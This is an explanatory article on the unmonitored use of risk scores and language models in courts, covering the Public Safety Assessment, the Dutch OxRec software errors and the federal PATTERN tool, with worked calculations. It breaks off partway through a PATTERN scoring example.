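# Unintended consequences of unmonitored AI systems in legal decision-making

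## How AI tools reach a court's decision, and what it means to monitor them

Courts decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, how long a sentence should last and when a prisoner may leave early. For many of these decisions, judges can now use computed risk scores or language models. A risk score, the older tool, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, be arrested again or miss a court date, and judges often see it as "low", "medium" or "high". Language models are newer and are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some judges and their staff use them to look up law, summarise documents and occasionally draft text.

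Monitoring such a tool means continuing to check its code, its inputs and outputs, how people use the outputs, and what happens afterwards, once the court has started using it. In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, Robert Buckland (2025), a former British justice secretary, calls the opposite habit "devolve and forget", where officials hand a task to a machine and nobody supervises it.

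### Two kinds of tool

Researchers build a risk score from the records of many people whose later conduct they know. They look for facts associated with reoffending or missed hearings and turn those facts into a formula. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American judges see when deciding whether to release someone before trial, is a useful example because its rules are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013, and an initiative named Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now helps courts adopt it. According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, the developers had 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half. The rest had missing data or involved people who had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss court (statisticians call this the problem of selective labels).

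Risk scores are used well beyond bail. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department guide, also covers jail, prison, parole and probation. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) found three risk measures in every pre-sentence report in England and Wales. The probation service writes these reports for the court after interviewing the offender. One measure estimates the chance of a proven new offence within one year and within two years. Durham's police used another score to select medium-risk people for a four-month programme instead of charging them.

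*Promises and Perils* (Choe-Groves and Johns, 2025), by a US federal judge and her law clerk, explains that a language model learns patterns among words from a large body of text and then predicts what comes next, without any concept of fact. It can therefore produce fluent but false statements, including citations of cases that do not exist. Legal research companies try to prevent this by having the model retrieve real documents before it writes. Buckland cites a 2024 Stanford study in which such products still gave wrong information roughly 18% of the time, though results from products of that age are weak evidence about current ones.

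A risk score predicts a definite event, so someone monitoring it can check the records and count how often it was right. No later event shows whether a legal memo was right, so someone has to read it and look up the cases.

### How widely courts use them

Zilka and colleagues knew of no complete list of the tools used in British criminal justice, and American counts are patchy. *Where Are PRAI Being Used* counts 11 whole states and 178 further counties that use one of the common national pretrial tools, but that count seems to date from about 2020. For the PSA alone, APPR's more recent *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, and some counties joined as late as 2024. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) report in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that the tool had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts by December 2025.

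The best figures on language models come from a survey of American federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of those had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. When given a list of named tools, 38.4% said they had never used any of them, but elsewhere in the survey 50.9% said they did not use AI in their work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only 1.8% said they used AI to "make decisions" and 4.5% to "inform" them. The 1.8% is two judges, and the survey may have missed others, since judges who let a chatbot decide cases have a strong reason not to answer.

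LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey in which 17% of 443 judges and court staff said their court was using generative AI. In the next year's edition, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), just over 10% of 116 respondents said their court had built AI into its operations. The two questions differ, so the lower figure probably doesn't reflect a decline. (Thomson Reuters also sells AI research software to lawyers and courts.) The more important finding is that an overwhelming majority of the 2026 respondents used AI themselves, mostly on public platforms such as ChatGPT. A court that has never adopted a tool has no contract for it, no log of its use and no one in charge of checking it, even if many people at the court use it.

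### From a criminal record to a ruling

To see where mistakes can enter, it helps to follow one PSA score from the arrest to the judge's order.

Some risk tools start from an interview or a questionnaire, but the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts from official databases, including the person's age, pending charges, past convictions and missed hearings. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) prohibits staff from using anything that people report about themselves. This keeps out self-serving answers, but it also excludes information from the one person who would know at once that a conviction on the record belongs to somebody else.

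Much of the manual deals with records that are inconsistent or incomplete. A man may be 21 according to the birth date in a jail database and 31 according to the national record, and the formula treats those ages differently. When a record does not show whether an out-of-state conviction was a felony, staff usually count it as a misdemeanour. Some jurisdictions treat a guilty plea awaiting sentence as a conviction and others treat it as a pending charge, so the same history can produce different scores. The records also come from busy offices, and respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey ranked data entry as the most error-prone task in handling a case.

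The formula next turns these facts into three scores. In APPR's *How the PSA Works*, four of the facts count toward the score for missing court, seven toward the score for a new arrest and five toward the score for a violent arrest, each with its own points. The *PSA Scoring App* can compute the scores, apply the local rules and prepare the report. If a programmer enters one weight incorrectly, everyone to whom that weight applies gets a wrong total. Such a mismatch between the published model and its software is an implementation error, and one such error distorted a Dutch probation score for seven years.

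The software then converts the points into categories. The risks of missing court and of a new arrest each become a score from 1 to 6. The risk of violence becomes a flag that is either present or absent, so a person just over the threshold gets the same result as someone far above it. A local table, the Release Conditions Matrix, matches the scores to conditions of release. Severson and colleagues point out that identical scores may lead to different conditions because each jurisdiction writes its own matrix. San Francisco, for instance, sets a higher level of supervision for certain charges than the score alone would produce.

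The judge receives all this in a report, which can mislead even when every entry follows the rules. Suppose a man on release for a violent offence misses a hearing and the prosecutor charges the absence as a new crime. The absence is now his "current offence", the violent charge becomes "pending", and the answer to whether the current offence is violent changes from yes to no. APPR's manual asks staff to tell the judge about the earlier charge separately, but this depends on someone remembering to do it.

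Last, the judge reads the report, listens to the lawyers, and may decide against the tool's recommendation. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes interviews with 13 judges who adopted language models early, all of whom said that judges must remain "the deciders". But judges affected by automation bias probably don't feel that they are handing over a decision. One judge in the federal survey recalled a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for another on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI-generated memo were fake, LawNext reports. The clerk had already done the research herself, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

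### Ranking people and getting the numbers right

Studies of risk scores rely on two measures of accuracy, and a tool can do well on one and fail on the other. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people scored at 20% will reoffend.

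Suppose a tool gives ten people scores of 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70, 75, 85 and 90%. Over the next two years, the people at 70 and 90 reoffend and the other eight do not. Pairing each of the two reoffenders with each of the eight others makes 16 pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the reoffender had the higher score. The person at 90 scored higher than all eight others, and the person at 70 scored higher than all but the two at 75 and 85. The reoffender therefore had the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

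The tool ranked people in nearly the right order, but it was poorly calibrated. Its scores add up to 600%, which means it predicted six reoffenders, and there were two, so it overstated the risk threefold. Dividing every score by three would lower the prediction to two, the actual number, without changing the order or the AUC of 0.875. A judge who detained everyone above 50% would hold six of the ten people under the original scores and nobody under the reduced ones.

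Real tools rank people much less accurately than this. In the earlier studies that Severson and colleagues review, the PSA's AUCs in Kentucky ranged from 0.67 to 0.70. In Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, the first study found AUCs of 0.64 for missed court dates and for new arrests, but only 0.57 for new violent arrests. The violence flag, presumably the hardest output for a judge to ignore, predicted little better than chance there.

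There are hints of a calibration problem in New Mexico. The PSA's scores run from 1 to 6 and are not percentages, so the risk that a 3 represents depends on how people with a 3 behave in that place. In the cases that Severson and colleagues analysed, 90% of people with the lowest score for missing court appeared, against 48.5% of those with the highest, a drop of about 8 percentage points for each step on the scale. The appearance rate was 78.9% in one of the two districts and 65% in the other, a gap of 14 points. The average scores were only half a step apart (2.66 and 3.15, over a wider set of cases), which would account for perhaps 4 of those points. This is a rough estimate, and the researchers did not adjust the gap for differences in offences or court practice, but the same score seems to have gone with a higher risk of a missed hearing in one district than in the other.

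### Validation, drift and monitoring

A validation is a one-time test of a tool's predictions against known outcomes in a given population. Severson and colleagues received 53,268 cases for their validation of the PSA but could use only 10,872. They dropped cases without complete outcomes or enough time on release, and left out whole districts with unreliable jail data. At least 40.5% of cases lacked a log of the person's release, and many of the existing logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the people who remained, so the researchers could not test whether the PSA worked equally well across groups.

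Even a tool that validated well can lose accuracy because the population, the law or the practice has changed since researchers built the model. This loss is called drift. APPR's manual contains an example, although it treats the matter as a scoring question. A state raises the age of adult criminal responsibility from 16 to 18. A woman whom an adult court convicted at 17, under the old law, still has that conviction counted in her score. A girl who does the same thing at 17 today goes to juvenile court, and the PSA ignores juvenile history, so the two will have different scores for the same conduct even though the formula has not changed.

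Monitoring would pick this up, but it takes more than one kind of check. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* has checklists on whether staff are trained to score correctly and whether the court reviews its practices every year. Such a review could catch careless scoring but not drift, which shows only when someone repeatedly compares outcomes with both the total scores and the individual factors behind them. Severson and colleagues describe a 2024 retest of the PSA in Bernalillo County in which the overall AUCs had held steady, but some of the age factors had almost no connection with what people went on to do.

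### Why courts rarely notice a failure

Outcomes come late, and often nobody collects them. The British reconviction score looks up to two years ahead, so even with perfect records, a fault would show only after two years of sentences. The wait has been longer in San Juan County, New Mexico, which began using the PSA in February 2020. The county supplied 13,651 cases to the study by Severson and colleagues, more than any other county, but its district was among those with unusable jail data. Nearly six years after the county adopted the PSA, the researchers therefore could not measure how well the scores predict there.

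Judges also meet defendants one at a time. If a tool gives a defendant a 20% chance of reoffending and the person does not reoffend, the estimate may well have been right. Suppose the true rate for defendants rated at 20% is only 10%, and a judge learns the outcomes for 20 of them. She should expect four to reoffend and will typically see two, but even if the tool were accurate, two or fewer would reoffend about one time in five. With 500 defendants, the same error would mean about 50 reoffenders instead of 100, a gap far too large to be chance, but no single judge has records for that many. Differences between groups stay hidden from individual judges for the same reason. ProPublica journalists had to work across many cases in Broward County, Florida, to report that a widely used tool rated Black defendants as higher risk even when they went on to have no new arrest. The Center for Justice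 Innovation's *As AI Shapes the Future, Courts Can Learn from the Past* (2026) cites this finding as a warning to courts adopting AI.

Appeals do not replace monitoring, because an appeal court reviews the judge's ruling rather than the tool. It considers whether the judge applied the law properly and had adequate reasons, and a judge who cites reasons besides the score has usually met that standard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American challenge, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the score had not been the deciding factor. The manufacturer treated the software's method of calculating the score as a trade secret, and the court never examined it.

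That leaves the defendant, who has the strongest motive to check. With a tool like the PSA, whose points are public, she could in principle redo the sum if she or her lawyer gets the nine answers and has time before the hearing. Even an expert would struggle to check many other tools. Zilka and colleagues had to work out which tools British agencies use from published reports, news articles, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers, and they often found too little information to judge whether a tool worked.

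## The Dutch probation score that was miscalculated for seven years

The Dutch probation service advises courts with the help of a risk score called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool). The formula is public, yet the service's software calculated the score incorrectly from 2018 until the autumn of 2025. Government inspectors discovered the error by reading the program code. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, January 2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms, describes their findings.

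Three organisations make up the probation service. Prosecutors and courts ask them for reports on suspects and convicted people. These reports cover the risk of a new offence and the conditions that might reduce it, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. A report can influence the sentence a prosecutor asks for, and a judge may consider it when choosing a prison term or releasing someone early. Probation officers have to complete OxRec for everyone they report on. They used it just over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If the earlier years were similar, the faulty software produced roughly 300,000 scores.

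The officer enters thirteen facts: sex, age, time spent in detention, whether the current offence is violent, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, employment, income, a score for the person's neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. OxRec then estimates the chance of any new offence (the "general" risk) and of a violent one, within one year and within two. A general risk below 30% counts as low, 30 to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent risk, the limits are 10% and 30%. The software copies the percentages and labels into the officer's report, which goes to the court.

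### Three mistakes in the code

A group led by the Oxford psychiatrist Seena Fazel built OxRec from the records of Swedish prisoners. When the Dutch probation service asked them to test it on Dutch data before the launch, it predicted far too many new offences. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, corrected this by lowering the formula's starting risk and adjusting how strongly the answers count. People who had not been in prison reoffended less than people leaving prison, so they published a separate formula for each group.

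The probation service's software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made non-prisoners' risk look too high and prisoners' risk look too low.

A second mistake partly hid the first. The software counted anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Because the formulas were swapped, it scored these people with the prisoner formula, which was the right one for them.

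The third mistake was a wrong number in the calculation of general risk. Each answer raises or lowers a person's total by a fixed amount. The published amount for drug misuse is 0.571, but the software used 0.512, so it underestimated the risk of people who misused drugs. The Inspectorate established from the version history, code and design documents that all three errors had been there since the service began using OxRec.

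To see what they did to one person, take a man who has served a year in prison and misuses drugs. Suppose his other twelve answers add up to −0.6 (an invented value). The Dutch formula for the general risk within two years is:

risk = 1 − S^exp(c × (total − 0.039))

S is the share of people expected not to reoffend when the expression in the inner brackets is zero, and c sets how strongly the answers count. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and c is 0.8604. For non-prisoners, S is 0.5612 and c is 0.7741. The constant 0.039 corrects for a question about migration background that the Dutch version leaves out.

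Calculated properly, the man's total is −0.6 + 0.571 = −0.029. Subtracting 0.039 gives −0.068, and multiplying by 0.8604 gives −0.059. The exponential of that is 0.943, and 0.4450 to the power 0.943 is 0.466. Subtracting this from 1 gives a risk of 53.4%, which is high.

The software adds 0.512 instead, which makes the total −0.088 and the bracket −0.127. It then uses the non-prisoner formula, so it multiplies by 0.7741 to get −0.098. The exponential of that is 0.906, and 0.5612 to the power 0.906 is 0.592. Subtracting this from 1 gives the risk reported to the court, 40.8%, which is medium.

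The table repeats the sum for the same man with a shorter prison term and with no prison term. It keeps his other answers at −0.6 throughout, which is a simplification because those answers include time served.

| Time in prison | Published formula | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 53.4% (high) | 40.8% (medium) |
| Four months | 53.4% (high) | 51.6% (high) |
| None | 42.2% (medium) | 51.6% (high) |

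In the middle row, the first two mistakes cancel out, and the remaining error, the wrong drug value, lowers the score by less than two points. The swap had a much larger effect. Even without the drug error, it moved a non-prisoner from "low" to "medium" whenever the correct score was between about 24 and 30%, and from "medium" to "high" when it was between about 40 and 50%.

### How many people got the wrong label

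To estimate the size of the errors, the Inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers and calculated the risk for each one twice, first as the developers had intended and then as the probation service's software did it. The software underestimated general risk in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overestimated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. For violent offences, where the two formulas differ less, the average error was about one point in either direction.

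A five-point error often leaves the label unchanged, since 34% and 39% are both medium. The label for general risk was wrong in 21% of the combinations (too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%), and the label for violent risk was wrong in about 6%.

The Inspectorate's figure of 21% of "cases" is a share of simulated combinations of answers, not of the people whom probation officers assessed. According to an annex on the method, the simulation used just over 2.9 million combinations and no real files. Each combination counts once, however rare it is. In the Dutch data that Fazel and colleagues used, 76% of the prisoners had served less than six months and only 4% had served two years or more, yet the simulation gives these two groups the same weight. It must also include a very large number of combinations with a severe mental illness, a diagnosis that 3% of the Swedish prisoners had. The software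 underestimated the risk for long-term prisoners and people with severe mental illness, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often the scores were too low.

The sample from that Dutch test suggests that the swap raised more scores than it lowered. It would have raised the scores of the 6,329 non-prisoners and lowered those of the 1,962 prisoners known to have served six months or more, a ratio of about three to one. Most of the other prisoners had served shorter terms and would have got the right formula by accident. The data are from 2011 and 2012, and today's mix of suspects and prisoners may be different. Still, the Inspectorate's conclusion that a correct score would usually have been higher is doubtful for real people, at least where the errors were large. The direction of the errors affects who was harmed, because scores that are too low mainly endanger the public, whereas scores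 that are too high can lead to defendants losing their freedom.

A smaller problem is that the simulation's "correct" score includes migration background and severe mental illness, the two questions that the Dutch version leaves out. The probation service deliberately removed the question about migration background, because scoring people by origin would conflict with the ban on discrimination in the Dutch constitution. Some of the simulated errors therefore come from omitting this question, and nobody should fix them by restoring it. For general risk, the omission changes the score by at most about three points, so it cannot explain the errors of 15.

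### A Swedish model for Dutch suspects

Even if the software had worked correctly, it would have run a model built for a different population. In *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) derived OxRec from data on 37,100 people who had left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They wanted to identify prisoners who might benefit from addiction treatment or other help on release. They cautioned that the model would probably be less accurate in prison populations unlike Sweden's, and that its accuracy for individuals was too low to justify preventive detention.

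Dutch probation officers apply the score to people leaving prison, people with community sentences and suspects who have not been convicted. They also use it during supervision, although Fazel and colleagues had written in their Dutch study that the tool describes a person at one moment and "cannot be used to monitor risk in the community".

The Dutch version also defines eleven of the thirteen inputs differently from the Swedish one. In Sweden, a person counted as employed with at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also accepts voluntary work and caring for children. The developers calculated the weight of each answer under the Swedish definitions, so the weight given to a Dutch "yes" may be based on a somewhat different group of people.

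The two missing questions, on severe mental illness and migration background, caused a different problem. The Dutch data contained nothing on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the researchers set it to "absent" for everyone. Recalibration corrects the average for the whole group, but it doesn't correct the individual scores of people who have such an illness. An officer who knows that a man suffers from psychoses has no place to enter it, so his score comes out lower than it would if the illness were counted. If such illness is as common among Dutch clients as it was among Swedish prisoners, this would affect about 1,300 of the 43,500 scores a year. Everyone receives 30.75% of the weight for migration background, because that was the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners.

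According to the Inspectorate, leaving out a question properly requires re-estimating all the weights, because each depends on the others. The service could have done this during the first Dutch test, or later with the data it had collected since 2018. Fazel and colleagues had considered re-estimating the weights but decided against it. They wanted to test the tool rather than build a new one, and after the simpler correction the predicted totals matched the observed ones. Both positions are reasonable for their purpose, but a probation report concerns one person, and matching totals are little evidence that a particular kind of person gets the right score.

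The model also ranked Dutch people less accurately than Swedish people. According to the Inspectorate, the AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. The 0.75 is for violent offences within one year, but the proper comparison is the Swedish two-year figure, which was 0.76. The drop was smaller in England, where *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.71 for 1,770 people. Fazel and colleagues defended the Dutch result by pointing out that two better-known tools had reached only 0.60 and 0.55 in field studies in Belgium. The PSA also achieved about 0.68 in Kentucky, so OxRec ranked people about as accurately as an ordinary risk score.

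The probation service uses three other scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Inspectors found no errors in their code, but as far as the Inspectorate could establish, nobody has tested two of them on a Dutch population. The risk labels are also easy to misread because the thresholds differ between scores. "High" begins at a risk of 19.6% on STATIC-99R, one of the three, but on OxRec it begins at 50% for general offences and 30% for violent ones. Officers see no percentage for the sexual offence scores, so they cannot easily notice the difference.

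### Whether a validation could have exposed the swap

The Dutch test could not have caught the errors because it did not use the software that contained them. Fazel and colleagues took records from 2011 and 2012 and calculated the scores themselves in a statistics program. Any later study that did the same would have confirmed that the published formula worked, even while the service's own system kept producing different scores.

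Suppose instead that researchers had compared the scores from the probation service's own system with later convictions. They would probably have started with the AUC. The swap raised every non-prisoner's score but left their order unchanged, because both formulas turn a higher total into a higher risk. The AUC for non-prisoners would therefore have been the same as with the right formula, apart from the slight effect of the wrong drug value. The Dutch test had reported separate AUCs for prisoners and non-prisoners, and anyone repeating it the same way would have found nothing odd in the result for non-prisoners.

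The ranking among prisoners did change, because the software lowered the scores of those who had served six months or more and left the rest alone. Even so, the AUC might have hardly changed. In the Swedish study, Fazel and colleagues found that longer imprisonment went with less violent reoffending, so the mistake moved long-term prisoners' scores in a direction that was partly right.

The swap would have been easier to see if both groups had been in one calculation. In the example above, the correct formula puts the man who served a year eleven points ahead of the man who was never in prison, but the software puts him eleven points behind. Enough reversed pairs would lower the combined AUC. But researchers could have attributed the lower AUC to other causes, such as the Swedish data or the changed definitions.

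Checking calibration, by comparing predicted reoffending rates with actual ones, would have been much more informative. In the Dutch test, 28% of non-prisoners committed a new offence within two years. If a person's correct score is 28%, the prisoner formula gives him about 35%, which also moves him from low to medium risk. Checking thousands of completed cases would have revealed that gap, but only after two years. A programmer could have found the error on the first day by entering one invented person and comparing the result with the published formula.

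The Inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors and no regular validation. No single person or committee was responsible for the scores, and knowledge about them was spread across the three organisations. In 2019, Fazel and colleagues mentioned in their article that a further Dutch validation using new cases was under way, but six years later the probation service had no plans for repeated checks.

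### What probation officers did with the score

OxRec was supposed to correct probation officers' judgement. Officers rarely find out whether the people they assess reoffend, so they learn little from experience about their own accuracy. The probation service wanted them to compare their gut feeling with a score based on similar people. The instructions for OxRec state that the score supports an officer's judgement and does not replace it. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons.

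Other parts of the training gave the opposite message. In an internal podcast, trainers told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. Officers who thought a "low" should be a "medium" were told they could check whether the percentage was a point or two short of the next category and adjust their view accordingly. The software is typically off by five or six points, so a gap of one or two is meaningless.

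The program's layout gave the score further weight, because officers completed OxRec last and had to enter their own final judgement immediately after seeing the result. The Inspectorate warns that people in this position tend to stay close to the number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Officers also did not see how much each answer had contributed to the score, so it was hard to trace the cause of a strange result.

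In 2023 and 2024, probation officers' final judgement agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases. This alone doesn't prove that they deferred to the score, since two sound assessments of the same person should often agree. The interviews are better evidence, though inspectors spoke to only five officers. Some said that the score counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to explain their judgement in full and felt free to disagree. A 2021 statistical study by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the officer's final judgement, and that for violence OxRec had the most. The researchers did not consider OxRec decisive for the overall judgement.

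It is harder to tell how much the errors affected decisions by judges and prosecutors. Inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention OxRec, and the total is certainly higher because Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. All 97 referred to general risk, where the errors were largest. But judges may have relied heavily or hardly at all on the scores they mentioned, and the Inspectorate did not investigate how judges or prosecutors used them.

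### The warning of 2020

OxRec had attracted public criticism long before the inspection. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a professor who had studied the tool, objected to its neighbourhood score in an article in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*. He argued that because some districts have many residents with a migration background, the score could stand in for ethnicity even though the service had removed the direct question about it.

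Fazel and two co-authors replied in the same journal that the Dutch version contained no question about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The minister for legal protection told parliament that the item selected people by their social and economic position, not by race or origin. Neither reply addresses Van Dijck's point that social and economic position overlaps with ethnicity. A question about income or address can disadvantage an ethnic group without mentioning it.

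The claim of a small effect was also a weak defence. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose standards the Inspectorate applied, treats both neighbourhood and income as likely substitutes for race or nationality. An organisation may use them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. A neighbourhood score that barely changes the result seems unlikely to meet that condition. Nobody had measured the effect of income. The Inspectorate concluded that OxRec in its current form broke the ban on discrimination, although it had not measured whether people with a migration background received worse scores.

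After 2020 the probation service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination. It also never carried out the privacy assessment that European data protection law requires for this kind of profiling. Van Dijck had criticised the choice of inputs and had no reason to suspect the code. But taking his objection seriously would have meant comparing scores with and without the neighbourhood item, and that comparison might have revealed that the results did not match the published formula.

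### The repair and the pause

Inspectors told the directors of the three organisations about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, but officers kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, they would have completed about 25,000 more assessments in those seven months, some with the formulas still swapped. The Inspectorate considered it logical to fix every error as soon as possible, or to suspend the tool if that took too long. It did not make this a firm demand, because the service had warned of serious disruption to its work.

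The government's reply is the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated the day of the pause. In it State Secretary A.C.L. Rutte explained that officers would continue to assess the risk of reoffending with their structured questionnaire, and that a colleague might check the result in place of OxRec. The service accepted all five of the Inspectorate's recommendations: clear responsibility for its algorithms, regular validation and retraining, verification of the software after every change, compliance with the legal standards, and a progress report every six months. (The two sides had disagreed over whether OxRec falls under the EU's AI Act at all.)

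Rutte aims to bring the score back, but the service must first check the whole implementation and investigate whether the neighbourhood and income items discriminate. He expected to inform parliament in the autumn of 2026.

Rutte regretted the wrong risk categories but wrote that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether they had led to different advice, let alone different court decisions, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed. He is right about the judgement, but the scores could probably be recalculated. The Inspectorate suggested retraining the model on data collected since 2018, so the service has apparently kept the answers that officers entered. Running those answers through the correct formula would show who had received the wrong risk category and whether it was too high or too low, and would replace the simulation's 21% with an actual count. The service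 could then look first at people whose score was too high and whose officer had agreed with it. Rutte's letter contains no plan to recalculate the old scores or to inform the people concerned.

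## Scoring mistakes in American risk tools, and who found them

Inspectors found the Dutch errors by reading code, but scoring mistakes in American risk tools were found in other ways. Outside researchers found errors in the federal prison tool during a review that Congress had ordered. In San Francisco, the agency that prepared the scores admitted a wrong answer on a man's form only after police had arrested him for murder. A New York prisoner found a mistake on his own form by comparing it with other prisoners'.

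The San Francisco and New York mistakes were input errors, in which someone gave the tool a wrong answer and the formula worked as designed. The federal tool, like the Dutch one, had errors in its formula, so even correct answers could produce a wrong score.

### PATTERN and its yearly review

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) rates people in the custody of the US Federal Bureau of Prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 called for such a tool and requires the Justice Department to review and validate it every year. The department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, runs the reviews. The latest seems to be the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers people who left federal prison in the year ending September 2019.

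The tool adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses. It has separate point tables for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. The total puts a prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Prisoners whose offences do not rule them out earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five. Jim Felman, a Florida lawyer, went further in GPB's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022), an NPR report, saying that some prisoners can use the programmes to get out early and the rest cannot.

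The Justice Department rushed to finish the first version of the tool to meet a deadline from Congress, according to GPB, and it went into use in January 2020. That August, the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for the yearly review. They began with the tool's data and program files and found several discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the items.

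Some of these errors were typos in the scoring rules that the department had published in January 2020. A prisoner could have checked his total against the published rules and found the sum correct, but he would have had no way of knowing that the rules were wrong. Hester and Labrecque could tell because they had the original data and code.

The department made the corrections in two steps. After Hester and Labrecque's review came out in January 2021, the Bureau of Prisons fixed the typos on its forms. It kept the old weights, which the developers had calculated from faulty data, because the department wanted to consult an independent committee and get the attorney general's approval before changing them. The review had taken about five months, and the department took another fifteen to adopt a rebuilt version, 1.3, in April 2022.

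GPB reported that about 14,000 people were still in the wrong risk category after the first corrections. The Institute's 2024 review describes the episode but gives no number. Even if 14,000 is right, it doesn't show how many people lost credits, because a wrong category can be too low as well as too high.

### What the latest review found

Hester and Labrecque tested version 1.3 on 35,136 men and 5,157 women. They counted a new arrest (excluding most traffic offences) or a return to federal custody as reoffending. Using each person's last score before release, they found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776, well above those of the PSA or the Dutch version of OxRec. Within three years, 9.6% of the men rated minimum risk had reoffended, compared with 31.4% at low, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high risk.

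The same PATTERN score corresponds to different risks of reoffending in different groups. The table compares men in other groups with white men who had the same score. A minus sign means that fewer of them reoffended, so PATTERN overestimated their risk relative to white men's. The last column gives the share of non-reoffending men who had a medium or high general rating.

| Group | General reoffending (percentage points) | Violent reoffending (percentage points) | Non-reoffenders with a medium or high rating |
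|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | – | 19% |
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | 41% |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | 23% |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4 (could be chance) | 41% |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1 (could be chance) | 12% |

The last column partly reflects how often each group reoffends, and no tool can equalise every measure of error when those rates differ. The gaps between people with the same score are better evidence of bias, and the Institute calls them its leading concern. For Black women, the gap on the general scale grew from 6.9 points among those released in 2018 to 7.9 points among those released in 2019.

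Repairing the formula did not close these gaps. The researchers found much the same pattern in the earlier version, and Michigan Public (2022) quoted the department as expecting version 1.3 to "neither exacerbate nor solve" the problem. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who had followed the process, told the broadcaster that a tool based on criminal history, prison discipline and education will almost inevitably have disparities unless its makers correct for bias in policing, prosecution and prisons.

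On the general scale, the AUC was almost identical for men and women, and a "low" rating meant about a one-in-three risk of reoffending for either. Of the women who reoffended, 64% had a minimum or low rating, against 30% of the men, but this doesn't show that the scale works badly for women. Far more women than men have low ratings, so more of the women who reoffend come from that group. The scale for violence is weaker. Among women with a "high" rating, 21.4% had a new violent arrest within three years, compared with 38.7% of men with the same rating, though only 56 women had that rating.

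Like the Dutch test of OxRec, these reviews checked the formula, but they did not check the Bureau's own scoring. PATTERN was not yet in use when the people studied were released, up to September 2019, so the researchers calculated their scores afterwards from prison records.

The Bureau's scoring differs from the tested version in at least one way. The developers gave people credit for enrolling in a high-school equivalency course, whereas the Bureau also gives it to people on the waiting list. Being on the list therefore takes three points off a woman's general score and one point off a man's, which would not happen in the tested version. The Institute reported this in 2023 and again in August 2024. Its next review was to be the first to include people the Bureau had scored before their release.

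### One wrong answer or one wrong table

PATTERN's public point tables show how an input error differs from a formula error. A hypothetical 32-year-old prisoner has a high-school diploma and six "criminal history points", the federal measure of a person's criminal record. All his other answers score zero. On the general scale for men, he gets 21 points for his age, 16 for his record and −2 for the diploma. His total is 35, which is low risk.

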